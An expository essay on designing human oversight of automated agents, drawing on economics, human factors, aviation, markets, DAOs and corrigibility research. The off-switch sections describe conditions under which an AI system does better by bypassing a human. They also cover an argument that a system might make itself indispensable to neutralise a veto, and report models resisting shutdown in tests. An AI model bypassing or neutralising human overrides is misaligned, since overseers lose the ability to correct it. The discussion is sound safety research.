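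Giving a subordinate the right to decide encourages him, because the principal can no longer overrule him. Aghion and Tirole found that giving a principal too many subordinates also encourages them, because he can't investigate everything and each of them can expect his work to count. In their model, it is always best for a firm to overload its managers somewhat. Urgency also reduces the principal's control, because with little time he makes only a cursory check before approving.

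The subordinate may also prefer to keep the principal ignorant. He gains from informing her only if her favourite project is worth more to him than a fraction *e* of the value he gets from his own favourite, where *e* is his probability of being informed. If *e* is 0.8 and her favourite is worth only 60 per cent as much to him as his own, he prefers to say nothing.

A file agent presumably searches the drive just as thoroughly when it expects a refusal. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* that the economists' assumption of divergent interests doesn't carry over to AI agents, although an agent's dispositions can still drift from what its principal wants. The trade-off with initiative is therefore a weak reason for leaving software unchecked. This argument doesn't affect the 56 per cent figure, which depends only on who is informed and on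 the principal's willingness to follow.

She needn't always be willing to approve. The model assumes that the subordinate's favourite project does the principal no harm on average, but deleting a contract may do a great deal of harm. In a footnote, Aghion and Tirole consider a case in which one option would harm the principal and the subordinate can prove which one it is. She then does better to refuse until he has ruled out the harmful option. The office manager could likewise refuse every deletion unless the file names have been checked against the firm's register of contracts. She would regain some control without reading 4,000 entries, but only over the dangers she had thought of.

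### Why a well-meaning system might not ask

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives an AI system and a human exactly the same payoff, so the system has no conflicting goals that would give it a reason to avoid asking the human to decide. The paper shows that the system may still do better not to ask. It builds on *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), a simpler model in which the human knows everything the system knows, so the system loses nothing by letting her decide. In the newer game, each side may know something the other doesn't.

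One of their examples happens to concern deleting files. The human's computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The AI system has obtained a program to delete her files, and only it knows whether the program is a legacy one, written for version 1.0, or a modern one, written for 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely. Running the program has these payoffs for both sides, and not running it is worth 0:

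| | Legacy program | Modern program |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (nothing happens) | 5 |

The system can run the program, drop it, or ask the human. If it always asks, she has to answer without knowing the program's type. On version 1.0, approving would bring either a gain of 3 or a loss of 5, so she refuses. On version 2.0, it would bring either a loss of 1 or a gain of 5, so she approves. Her refusals count as 0, so the average payoff over the four cases is (0 + 0 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.

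They do better if the system runs legacy programs at once and asks only about modern ones. The human gives the same answers as before, but her refusals on version 1.0 now block only the modern programs, which would crash. The average payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4, or 1.75. However, the system sometimes runs a legacy program on version 2.0, which she would have refused if she had known it was a legacy program.

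If the system could tell her the program's type, she would approve the two good combinations and refuse the two bad ones, for an average payoff of 2. Bypassing her would then gain nothing. More generally, Garber and colleagues prove that a system that can pass on everything it has observed can always let the human decide without lowering the payoff. Conversely, if she can tell the system everything she knows, it never needs to ask her.

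The effects of partial improvements are less predictable. In a variant of the game, the operating system has three equally likely versions and the program has two equally likely types. Type A is worth 1 on version 1.0, −2 on version 1.1 and 3 on version 2.0. Type B is worth −5, 3 and 3 on the same versions. At first the human sees only the first digit of her version number, so she can't tell 1.0 from 1.1. The best plan is for the system to ask every time, which gives an average payoff of 1.

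If the operator can now see the full version number, asking her every time would raise the average to about 1.17, but running type A immediately and asking only about type B raises it to about 1.33. As long as she knows that a request always means type B, she can avoid the one disastrous combination, type B on version 1.0, without giving up type A on that version. Her better information makes the request a useful signal, so the system asks less often.

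Giving the system less information, or letting it send a few more messages, can also make it ask the human less often. If both sides act optimally, extra information never lowers their payoff. But if the human ignores what the request implies, better information can lead her to worse decisions, and the system may gain by keeping her less informed.

The game runs for one round, the human is perfectly rational, and there is no penalty for asking. Garber and colleagues leave open how often such cases arise outside their examples. They also warn that maximising a payoff isn't the same as doing everything a person wants. The students who regretted that an agent had sent their email without asking cared about having a say, which the payoff table doesn't include.

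### Do people use what the interface shows?

A fuller request removes the reason for the system to bypass the manager, but only if she understands it. Human factors researchers call an interface transparent if it lets the operator see what the automation is doing, why, and what it predicts will happen.

In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, Mercado and colleagues (2016) tested three levels of agent transparency with people who directed a mixed group of uncrewed vehicles. A software agent recommended a first and a second plan for each of 24 missions, eight at each level. The agent was wrong in three of every eight missions because of outside information, such as intelligence reports or the commander's intentions. As transparency rose, participants performed better and trusted the agent more, with no increase in workload or response time. The agent's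 errors may have been unusually easy to catch, since a person who sees its reasons can compare them with what the commander wants.

*Effects of Agent Transparency on Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (2017) reports two studies in which operators' trust in the agent rose as the interface showed more detail, but stopped rising once it also showed the agent's uncertainty. That is arguably a sensible reaction to learning that the agent is unsure.

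van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, reviewed 17 experiments and found a generally favourable but uneven picture. Transparency raised workload in only two of them. Its effect on response time varied, with faster answers in some experiments and slower ones in others. Twelve of the 17 relied on people with no expertise in the task.

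In one of the exceptions, licensed nuclear operators reported a better grasp of the situation when the automation identified both the failure and its cause, but not when it identified only the failure. When the researchers automated a whole plant start-up and added separate displays of the automation's activities, operators detected fewer deviations and verified less, so such displays can take attention away from the plant.

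### When an explanation makes a wrong answer persuasive

Overall accuracy can improve even if people catch no more of the system's mistakes. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025), students chose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 150 missions. A recommender gave correct advice 80 per cent of the time. The less transparent display showed how much weight the recommender gave to travel time, fuel use and the risk of discovery. The more transparent display also showed the recommender's calculations, so an attentive student could spot a missing or mistaken figure.

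In the first experiment, with 73 students, the fuller display raised the share of correct advice that students accepted from 88 to 92 per cent. It didn't help them reject wrong advice, and it made them more inclined to agree with the recommender in general. In the second, with 88 students, the fuller display again increased acceptance of correct advice and also sped up decisions, but it still didn't help students reject wrong advice. Tatasciore and colleagues pooled these results with their earlier studies and found that the fuller display reduced workload and decision time and improved overall accuracy, with all of the accuracy gain coming from accepting correct advice.

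That trade-off may not be worthwhile for the file agent. With the earlier figures, accepting an extra four percentage points of the good deletions gains 0.99 × 0.04 × 50, or about 2 per proposal. If the display also led the manager to catch two percentage points fewer of the bad deletions, at 10,000 each, the extra losses would cancel that gain. The experiments are too small to rule out a drop of that size.

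Letting students choose when to see a fuller display made their decisions no more accurate than a fixed display did. They asked for the fuller display on about 41 per cent of missions, mostly those they found difficult, and asked no more often when a mistake would cost them more money.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 308 people answered factual questions with a language model's help. Explanations made them rely more on the model's answers, whether those answers were correct or incorrect. They relied less on incorrect answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. The experiment is only indirect evidence about how people approve an agent's actions, because the participants were answering questions.

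Explanations seem to help when they make the answer easier to check. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023), people solved mazes with the help of a simulated AI system. Explanations led them to accept fewer wrong answers when the maze was hard and the explanation made checking much easier than solving it unaided. By that standard, "I selected only files that are no longer needed" is a poor explanation for the file agent to give. A link that opens the ten largest files is better, because the manager can see whether anyone still needs them.

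### Operators who only watch

What an operator knows when a request arrives also depends on what she was doing before. If she has only been monitoring the task, she may have to reconstruct its recent history, which she would know if she had been working on it herself. Human factors researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem.

In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), Endsley and Kiris studied people who made navigation decisions with the help of an expert system. When the system failed, those with a poorer grasp of the situation took longer to decide. Participants lost more awareness of the situation when the system had made the decisions by itself. The researchers attributed this mainly to the shift from working out an answer to passively receiving one, which would explain why a complete display may not prevent the loss.

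Attention also fades with time. In Mackworth's experiments in the 1940s, people watched a clock hand for two hours and had to report when it made a double jump. They missed noticeably more jumps after the first half-hour. Better automation makes this worse because it leaves less to notice. Van de Merwe and colleagues describe an "automation conundrum" in which the more reliable the system is, the less likely its supervisor is to notice critical information and step in effectively.

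The results of Mitchell's drone experiment suggest that an exception rule needn't put the operator out of the loop, but those sessions were short and busy. Software agents can run for much longer and take far more steps. Baum and colleagues give the example of an agent that handles dozens of messages an hour for a research leader. If she reviews each reply, she might as well write them herself. If she looks only at weekly totals, she may find out too late that the agent has been politely turning away students who needed her help.

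Baum and colleagues suggest that the operator put most of her effort in before and after the agent works. She would write its rules and values in advance, specify when it must refer a message to her, and later inspect what it did and revise the rules. Since she wouldn't have followed the earlier messages, the agent would need to include the relevant history when it refers one to her. For example, if it asks whether to decline a student's request for a meeting, it should also tell her that it has already declined two from the same student.

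The proposal is supported by philosophical argument but not by any experiment. It also relies on people to apply their own rules when the agent refers something to them, which the participants in Yan's study often failed to do.

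## Who can overrule whom, and under what conditions?

The IT contractor can set the agent to delete files once the drive is 98 per cent full, even if the office manager has fully understood the deletion request and refused it.

An override condition specifies who can override the system, what triggers the override, what it covers, what effort it takes, how long it lasts, and whether the system can resume by itself.

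| Item | The contractor's setting | What the firm still has to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Holder | The contractor, through a rule written months ago | Who else may change the rule |
| Trigger | The drive reaches 98 per cent | Whether one large video upload should be enough |
| Scope | Every file on the list, including those the manager refused to delete | Whether to exempt contracts |
| Effort | None for the contractor; a phone call for the manager, if anyone answers | Whether she needs a faster way to object |
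| Duration | Until the drive is below 98 per cent | Whether the agent stops there or finishes the list |
| Resumption | Deletion restarts whenever the drive fills up again | Whether a person must reset the rule first |

People tend to settle the first two items and forget the last. If the manager suspends the agent during an audit and it restarts by itself after 24 hours, she has only postponed the deletions, though she may believe she has forbidden them.

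### Limits that pilots can and cannot exceed

Aircraft designers disagree about how much effort an override should take. On many modern airliners, computers sit between the pilot's controls and the moving surfaces of the wings and tail, so they can keep the aircraft within its flight envelope, the range of speeds, angles and loads at which it can fly safely. In normal operation, an Airbus A320's computers stop the aircraft from banking beyond 67 degrees or pulling more than 2.5 g (2.5 times the force of gravity), however far the pilot moves the stick. The Boeing 777's computers make the controls harder to move once the bank passes about 35 degrees, but a pilot who applies more force can bank further.

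The argument for a hard limit is that it lets a pilot who suddenly sees a mountain pull the stick all the way back without worrying about a stall. Supporters of a soft limit argue that an emergency may require more than the designers allowed, and they often cite a China Airlines 747 that fell about 30,000 feet over the Pacific in 1985. The crew's recovery put roughly 5 g on an aircraft designed for 2.5, and everyone survived. But that 747 had no computers enforcing limits, and a hard limit on bank might have prevented the dive.

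Hard limits also depend on sensors. In 2014 two frozen sensors on a Lufthansa A321 gave its computers a false indication of an approaching stall, and they pushed the nose down. The aircraft lost about 4,000 feet. The crew got rid of the limit by switching off an air-data unit, so even this "hard" limit had an override, but only for someone who knew which unit to switch off. (A faulty sensor also played a part in the 737 MAX accidents, which a later section covers.)

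An override can also fail because the usual control input doesn't work in the current mode. At Nagoya in 1994, the crew of a China Airlines A300 accidentally activated the mode for abandoning a landing, then tried to land anyway. They pushed the control column forward, but the autopilot did not respond to manual inputs in that mode and trimmed the nose up. The aircraft stalled and 264 people died. Airbus's modified autopilot disconnects when a pilot pushes the column hard enough.

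### Taking control from an unconscious pilot

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) lets a computer take control of a fighter jet from its pilot. Pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground because they have blacked out in a hard turn, become disoriented or become absorbed in a target. Such crashes account for 26 per cent of aircraft losses and 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths, according to *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024).

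According to Air Combat Command, part of the US Air Force, the design rules require the system to activate only when the aircraft would otherwise hit the ground, and then to manoeuvre by itself. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that when a pilot from an allied country lost consciousness during a training flight, the system rolled his F-16 upright. Popular Science describes the system saving two more unconscious pilots over Nevada within about six months.

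The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, presumably a later count, lists 12 saves and 13 pilots. Both organisations helped to develop the system, so they have an interest in the numbers. Still, saves involving unconscious pilots near the ground are hard to dispute, because those pilots couldn't have pulled up. The laboratory's claim that the system can prevent 98 per cent of such crashes is easier to dispute, because it concerns crashes that haven't happened. A full assessment would also need the number of times the system took control unnecessarily.

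The pilot needn't do anything to receive this protection but can override it, according to Defence Blog. The recovery goes ahead unless the pilot cancels it within a very short window, so it still happens if the pilot is unconscious. A pilot who is awake and can see that the terrain data are wrong can cancel it. Because the pilot has the final say, a disoriented pilot could also cancel a correct recovery. The computer has control only briefly and returns it to the pilot once the aircraft is clear of the ground.

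### The collision over Überlingen

Airliners carry a different system, TCAS, which warns pilots about other aircraft. If two aircraft get too close, their units exchange signals to coordinate opposite manoeuvres, advising one crew to climb and the other to descend. At high altitude, pilots receive this "resolution advisory" about 35 seconds before the closest approach. They carry it out by hand, and the designers expected them to do so without waiting for an air traffic controller.

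On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev carrying 69 people and a Boeing 757 freighter with a crew of two were on crossing courses at 36,000 feet near Überlingen, in southern Germany. The account below draws on *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, from the US aviation regulator (FAA), and *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from Germany's accident investigators (BFU).

| Time (UTC) | Tupolev | Boeing |
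|---|---|---|
| 21:34:49 | The controller orders a descent to 35,000 feet | Level flight |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS advises a climb | TCAS advises a descent, and the crew begins one about two seconds later |
| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats the order to descend | Descending |
| 21:35:10 | Descending | TCAS advises a faster descent |
| 21:35:19 | Descending | The crew reports its TCAS descent to the controller |
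| 21:35:24 | TCAS advises a faster climb | Descending |
| 21:35:32 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

All 71 people aboard the two aircraft died. The Tupolev's copilot had pointed out the TCAS advisory to climb, but the commander had answered that the controller was guiding them down. The controller, who was working alone, didn't know about either advisory. He was dealing with a third aircraft at another screen when the Boeing's crew reported its descent. Maintenance had also disabled his visual conflict alert and main telephone line.

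Each crew followed its own training. The Tupolev's manual described the controller's instructions as the most important means of avoiding a collision and TCAS as an additional aid. The Boeing operator's manual gave the TCAS advisory priority over the controller's instructions. The TCAS manufacturer's guide could support either reading, because it called the system a backup to air traffic control but also told pilots to follow TCAS advisories that contradicted a controller's orders.

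The two aircraft collided that night because one crew obeyed the controller and the other obeyed TCAS. Either rule would probably have kept them apart if both crews had followed it. With TCAS, one aircraft would have climbed while the other descended. With the controller's instructions, the Boeing would have stayed at 36,000 feet, about 1,100 feet above where the Tupolev was when they collided.

There are still good reasons to put the advisory first. As the BFU argues, TCAS issues an advisory only when other ways of separating the aircraft have failed, and checking with the controller could use up the remaining time. The TCAS units on the two aircraft also coordinate their advisories, whereas the controller at Überlingen was instructing only one aircraft. In October 2002 the BFU asked the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's aviation agency, to give advisories priority over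 controllers' instructions. The agency adopted stronger rules on following advisories and never manoeuvring against them, which took effect on 27 November 2003.

Even with the rule in place, two aircraft near Bern came within 50 feet vertically and 0.6 nautical miles horizontally in 2011 after one crew began to follow its advisory and then switched to the controller's instructions, according to a news report that the forum user Squawk7777 (2013) reposted. Engineers also allowed for disobedience in a 2008 version of TCAS, which can reverse its advice in more situations, including some in which one crew flies the wrong way.

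### When should a machine accept being overruled?

For all of these aircraft, engineers and regulators decided in advance who could overrule whom. *The Off-Switch Game*, by the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, considers a system that can choose whether a person gets to overrule it. The system's only goal is to benefit the person, but it is unsure whether a particular act would do so. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the act and let her approve or refuse.

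Suppose the act is worth 10 to her with probability 0.7 and −10 with probability 0.3, and switching off is worth 0. Acting at once yields an average of

0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4.

If she always judges correctly, she approves the good act and refuses the bad one, so deferring to her yields

0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7.

The difference of 3 is the loss that her refusals prevent.

Now suppose she makes mistakes at a rate *x*, whether the act is good or bad. A good act then goes ahead with probability 1 − *x* and a bad one with probability *x*, and deferring yields

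0.7 × (1 − *x*) × 10 − 0.3 × *x* × 10 = 7 − 10*x*.

This is more than 4 only if *x* is below 0.3. Above that rate, a system whose only goal is her benefit does better by bypassing her.

When the possible gain and loss are equal, as here, the highest tolerable error rate equals the probability that the act is bad. A system that puts the probability that the act is good at 99 per cent should therefore defer only to someone who errs less than 1 per cent of the time. A larger possible loss raises this limit. If the bad outcome were −1,000 instead of −10, the same system should defer to anyone who errs less than about half the time.

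A person who often refuses good acts gives the system a much stronger reason to bypass her than one who carelessly approves bad ones. If she approved 86 per cent of bad acts, as the testers in Anthropic's experiment did, but never refused a good one, deferring to her would yield about 4.4. That is still slightly better than acting at once, because asking her carries no penalty. The advantage would disappear if she also refused more than about 6 per cent of good acts.

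Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a person who always judges correctly is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the system thinks the act could be either good or bad. They also consider a person who errs more often when less is at stake. They give a toddler riding alone to preschool in an autonomous car as an example of someone a machine shouldn't obey.

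The advantage of asking first can be very small. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives the example of an assistant deciding whether to book a hotel for a user, Alice. The booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking at once yields 40 on average, and asking her first yields 40.5. Neth points out that the assistant might mishear her. With these figures, asking becomes the worse choice if the assistant confuses yes and no more than about 1.2 per cent of the time.

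A designer could strengthen a system's incentive to defer by making it more uncertain. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a system with more uncertainty than the evidence warrants is less useful, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it must choose among.

### What the game takes for granted

The basic game, like the later version with private information, lasts one round and has no penalty for asking. In the basic game, the person's answer is also the only evidence of what she wants. If the system could learn her preferences in another way, it might disable the switch, investigate, and then decide for itself.

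The largest assumption is that the system already aims at the person's benefit. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) objects that building such a system is a difficult open problem. A system might also have the right aim but a wrong model of what benefits the person, a possibility that *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) includes in its mathematical model. Suppose the programmers left privacy out of the file agent's model of the manager's preferences. When she refuses to let it read the personnel folder, the agent may count her refusal as a mistake, and enough apparent mistakes would justify ignoring her under its model.

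Neth raises the more basic question of whether such a system would want the person's answer at all. The proof relies on the principle that free information never makes a decision worse on average. That principle holds for an agent that maximises expected value and is certain to revise its beliefs correctly, but it can fail for a cautious agent that gives extra weight to the worst case, because evidence is sometimes misleading. Neth acknowledges that nothing in the design of today's language models obviously corresponds to such decision rules, so the theorem can't be used to predict how they will behave.

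*The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) considers a system that treats its goal as settled and sees a human veto only as a risk to that goal, with no corrective value. Clark argues that even sincere concern for human welfare wouldn't remove the incentive to manage that risk. If five officials hold the veto over a system that serves a million people, any harm to those five barely changes total welfare. A system that cares about people still has a reason not to harm the officials, but it could make sure they never use the veto, perhaps by making itself indispensable, which would leave them with only formal authority.

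In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) defends the reasoning behind the off-switch game against a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, under which an agent that prefers to keep running will reliably try to prevent its own shutdown. Thorstad objects that nobody in Thornley's set-up has asked the agent to shut down. He argues that an urgent request is evidence that continuing would be dangerous, and that an agent that cares even moderately about people should change its plans.

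Clark and Thorstad disagree mainly about whether the system treats an override as evidence. Clark assumes that it doesn't, and admits that nobody knows how common such systems will be. Thorstad thinks that anyone who expects systems to ignore emphatic warnings needs to defend that expectation. The shutdown tests he reviews can't settle the question. Some models resisted shutdown, but clearer instructions removed most of the resistance, and the most extensive test involved only maths problems.

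### Do people override well?

Much in the game depends on the person's error rate, which only field evidence can establish. One of the most encouraging cases comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scored each case's risk from 1 to 20. If the predicted risk that a child would be removed from home was high enough, the tool marked the case for mandatory investigation, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to drop it.

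The county later discovered that a technical fault had produced some wrong scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores workers had seen and the actions they had taken. Their data covered 11,802 reports, some from before the tool's introduction.

Call workers caught many of the scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they sent almost 60 per cent for investigation when the true score was higher, compared with about 30 per cent of the others. After visiting the families, social workers offered services in more than half of the investigated cases with understated scores, compared with 15 per cent of the rest. This suggests that the call workers had noticed real danger and weren't just ignoring the tool.

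Workers were less good at spotting scores that were too high. They investigated 66 per cent of all cases marked mandatory and 57 per cent of those the fault had wrongly marked, so they overrode the label modestly more often when it was wrong. Many of the errors in the scores were also mild, and nobody knows what happened in every family that workers decided not to investigate.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) estimates how American bail judges' overrides of an algorithm affected misconduct by released defendants. About 90 per cent of the judges did worse when they overrode the algorithm than they would have done by following it, and the other 10 per cent did better. These estimates rely on comparisons between judges, because nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released.

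In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal et al., 2023), radiologists received an AI system's predictions about chest X-rays. The system alone was more accurate than most of the radiologists, yet its predictions didn't improve their diagnoses on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same image.

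Whether overrides help depends partly on how often the system is wrong. Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations and 100 are wrong. A reviewer who overrides half of the wrong ones corrects 50 mistakes. If she also overrides more than 50 of the 900 correct ones, or about 5.6 per cent, she does more harm than good, assuming all mistakes are equally serious. The fewer mistakes the system makes, the fewer correct recommendations she can override before doing net harm.

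The reviewer's knowledge also matters. Allegheny's workers had heard the call and could look up the family's records, which often still held the correct data even when the tool had read the values as zero. They had also done the job for years without a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues think all of this probably helped, though they couldn't test it. Angelova and colleagues found signs that the successful judges made more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked, while the others overreacted to striking details of a case.

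The type of error probably matters as well. If a family with a long history of investigations gets a low score, the score looks wrong to anyone who opens the file. An ordinary misprediction about whether a defendant will miss a court date can't be spotted this way, because even someone who has read the whole file can't be sure what the defendant will do.

Some overrides also reflect aims other than accuracy, and reviewers who can override a system can act on their biases as well as their knowledge. In research that De-Arteaga and colleagues summarise, judges in Maryland were more likely to accept a sentencing recommendation that was mistakenly lenient for a violent offence than one that was mistakenly harsh. Judges in Kentucky overrode low and moderate risk ratings more often for Black defendants than for white ones.

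The office manager's refusals are therefore most valuable when she has information that the agent lacks. If a client has just threatened to sue, she has a good reason to keep his old files, however long ago they were last used. If she has only the agent's list and a feeling that some files might be useful one day, her refusals may be no better than chance.

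## Can the action be delayed or stopped?

Suppose that on Friday a client threatens to sue, and the file agent is due to start deleting his old files at six that evening. If the office manager hears about the threat at four, she can delay the deletion. If she hears at ten past six, she can only interrupt it, and by Monday she can only try to undo it. A system can offer any one of these powers without the others, and different people may hold them.

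| Power | Who might hold it | What it requires of the system |
|---|---|---|
| Delay the act before it starts | The manager, the contractor, or a rule that makes every deletion wait | An announcement, a clock, and a last check for objections just before starting |
| Interrupt it while it runs | Anyone with a stop button or control over the agent's access to the drive | Small steps, a check for a stop command between them, and a safe point to stop at |
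| Undo it afterwards | Whoever controls the copies, here the storage provider | Copies, a record of what changed, and enough time for someone to notice |

How fast an interrupt works depends on how often the system checks for one. An agent that deletes 4,000 files in an hour and checks after every hundred can take 90 seconds to respond. If it checks after every file, it stops within about a second.

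Undoing an action gives people the most time, but it has a deadline too. If the storage provider keeps deleted files for thirty days and the firm reviews its contracts once a quarter, someone will probably notice a missing contract too late to restore it. Restoring a file also doesn't reverse what happened while it was gone, such as a lawyer missing a court date because she couldn't find the papers.

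### How long is long enough?

A veto window is usable only if it is longer than the time a person needs to notice the announcement, understand it, decide, and get the stop command to the system. Suppose the manager takes 2 seconds to notice, 6 to understand and 2 to decide, and the command takes 1 second to arrive. She needs

2 + 6 + 2 + 1 = 11 seconds.

If the system waits five seconds before acting, the supervisor's objection arrives six seconds too late. Noticing the request and transmitting the objection take three seconds, so she can stop only the mistakes that she can recognise and reject in the remaining two. A clearer request could save her several seconds, because understanding it takes the longest, whereas a faster connection would save one second at most.

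A pause that is too short for a considered veto can still be useful. A manager who has been following the work and already understands what the agent is about to do needs only 3 seconds to decide and send the command. A "hold" button would also help, because she could ask for more time without first reaching a decision about the files. She would need 2 seconds to notice, 1 to realise that she needs longer and 1 to transmit, which leaves 1 second to spare. And if the agent checks for a stop after each file, a veto after 11 seconds arrives 6 seconds into an hour's work, when the agent has deleted about seven files.

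Other programs can also use a pause that is too short for people. The best-known example comes from the stock market.

### The five-second halt of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by more than 5 per cent within minutes and then recovered almost as quickly. The E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index, was one of the most heavily traded products that day. Many traders had placed stop-loss orders, which turn into orders to sell once the price drops to a chosen level. In a falling market, each of these sales can push the price down far enough to trigger the next.

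According to *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the American futures and securities regulators (the CFTC and SEC), the exchange had a safeguard against this. The safeguard paused trading if the waiting stop-loss orders would have moved the price more than six points in either direction, and it did so for five seconds at 2:45:28 pm.

*Testimony of Terrence A. Duffy* (Duffy, 2010) gave Congress the exchange's account five days later. Duffy was executive chairman of CME Group, which owns the exchange. The price had dropped 12.75 points in about half a second. During the pause, the exchange matched no trades, but traders could change or cancel their orders and enter new ones, provided they named a price. Trading resumed at 1,056.75, and within three minutes the price had reached 1,097.

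Trading programs can place a great many orders in five seconds, which is too short a time for anyone to reconsider an investment. According to a passage from the regulators' final report quoted in Drum (2010), selling pressure eased and buying interest grew during the pause. The halt is therefore evidence that a short pause can break a chain reaction between machines, but not that a person can exercise judgement in five seconds.

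Even the first conclusion rests on one event. Duffy pointed out that many individual shares, which had no such safeguard, kept falling for minutes. But the E-mini was also much easier to trade than those shares and might have recovered first anyway. By his own account, several firms had started buying again at 1,056, apparently just before the pause took hold. He was also recommending that other markets adopt his exchange's mechanism. The CFTC and SEC noted that the mechanism had already halted the E-mini several times during the financial crisis of autumn 2008. Comparing all those halts with similar falls that nobody interrupted would provide much stronger evidence.

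A longer pause did less on 24 August 2015. The E-mini fell by 5 per cent before the stock market opened, and the exchange halted trading in it from 9:25 to 9:30. According to the SEC (2015), the largest fund tracking the same index then opened 5.2 per cent down and was 7.8 per cent down by 9:35. A fixed price limit had triggered this halt, and investors may simply have wanted to sell. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reported that, after the 2010 crash, members of an advisory committee thought the five-second pause had worked well but might be too short if major news broke.

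The regulators also investigated whether the New York Stock Exchange had made matters worse in 2010 by slowing its own trading, because orders may have gone to other exchanges with fewer buyers. Their preliminary report did not reach a conclusion. A software agent could cause the same problem if a hold covers only one of its routes to the files and it can still delete them another way, such as through the backup program.

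### Waiting periods in blockchain governance

Some blockchain organisations delay actions by days or weeks. A decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, lets holders of its tokens vote on changes to the software that manages its money. In many DAOs, that software carries out successful proposals automatically. Anyone can buy the tokens, so an attacker can buy enough votes to award himself the treasury. *On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who did this to a DAO called Synthetify.

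Of the 48 DAOs that Pahari and colleagues studied, 11 require a wait of one to seven days between a proposal and the start of voting, and 8 require none. Without a wait, an attacker can buy tokens and submit a proposal at almost the same time, before anyone else can react.

A second wait, called a timelock, may separate approval from execution. *Vote Delegation in DeFi Governance* (2025) describes a two-day timelock at Uniswap, a cryptocurrency exchange. The delay is meant to give the community time to review a decision and approve a replacement if it is harmful. But a binding vote under the same rules takes at least seven days, so a replacement proposed the moment a harmful change passed would still come at least five days too late. Two days might be enough for people to sell their tokens and leave.

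A delay is more useful if someone can cancel the action during it. The four platforms in *The Vulnerable Nature of Decentralized Governance in DeFi* (2023) combine execution delays with a "guardian", a small group of trusted users who can cancel a proposal. The delay also defeats flash-loan attacks without anyone having to intervene. A flash loan lets someone borrow a huge sum that must be repaid within the same transaction. If a vote and its execution can't both happen in that transaction, the attacker must return the borrowed tokens before he can benefit from them. These defences are imperfect, and the study also examines harmful proposals that passed.

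Pahari and colleagues argue that a guardian's veto makes a DAO safer but undermines its promise of decentralised government, because a few people can overrule the vote.

Lido, a service that pools customers' cryptocurrency to earn rewards, lets its customers delay decisions but not veto them. Holders of the LDO token vote on the rules, while customers hold a different token, stETH, and may have different interests. As Lido's *Governance Stack* explains, a decision that affects the service waits at least three days. If customers holding more than 1 per cent of all stETH object, the wait grows to between 5 and 45 days, depending on how much stETH the objectors hold. Above 10 per cent, the system blocks all decisions until the objectors have withdrawn their money.

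According to Lido's *Dual Governance*, voters can cancel a contested proposal during the delay. If they don't, it can eventually go ahead, but customers who objected will have had a chance to leave first. This works like the hold button, since a small group can delay a decision without having to persuade the rest. Lido's pages describe how the mechanism should work but give no evidence of how it performs in a real dispute. A compulsory wait can also delay an urgent repair, so organisations that use one need another way to handle emergencies.

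### A legal minimum of five seconds for weapons

In April 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US advocacy group, proposed that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. Commanders could waive the rule when a mission required it, but they would have to notify Congress. The law would also exempt defensive systems that must act immediately. The group's article *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show* cites Trophy and Iron Fist, which protect vehicles by destroying incoming rockets within milliseconds, and systems that shoot down mortar shells.

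The figure comes mainly from research on drivers who take back control from an automated car. According to the group, people can't build even a minimal grasp of the situation in less than about three seconds. Their understanding improves until about seven seconds and only slowly after that. But a driver looks up at a familiar road, while a naval officer may have to judge whether a radio signal and a satellite image belong to the same boat. The group acknowledges that it relied on drivers because there is little research on weapons operators.

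One objection to a delay is that an enemy whose weapons don't wait will shoot first. The group replies that American air-defence systems such as Aegis and Patriot already give their supervisors a few seconds to intervene. But the group puts that time in the "low single-digit seconds", so the examples don't establish that armies can tolerate a delay as long as five seconds, only that they can tolerate some delay. Commanders are also most likely to seek a waiver in a fast-moving battle, when operators are most inclined to trust the machine.

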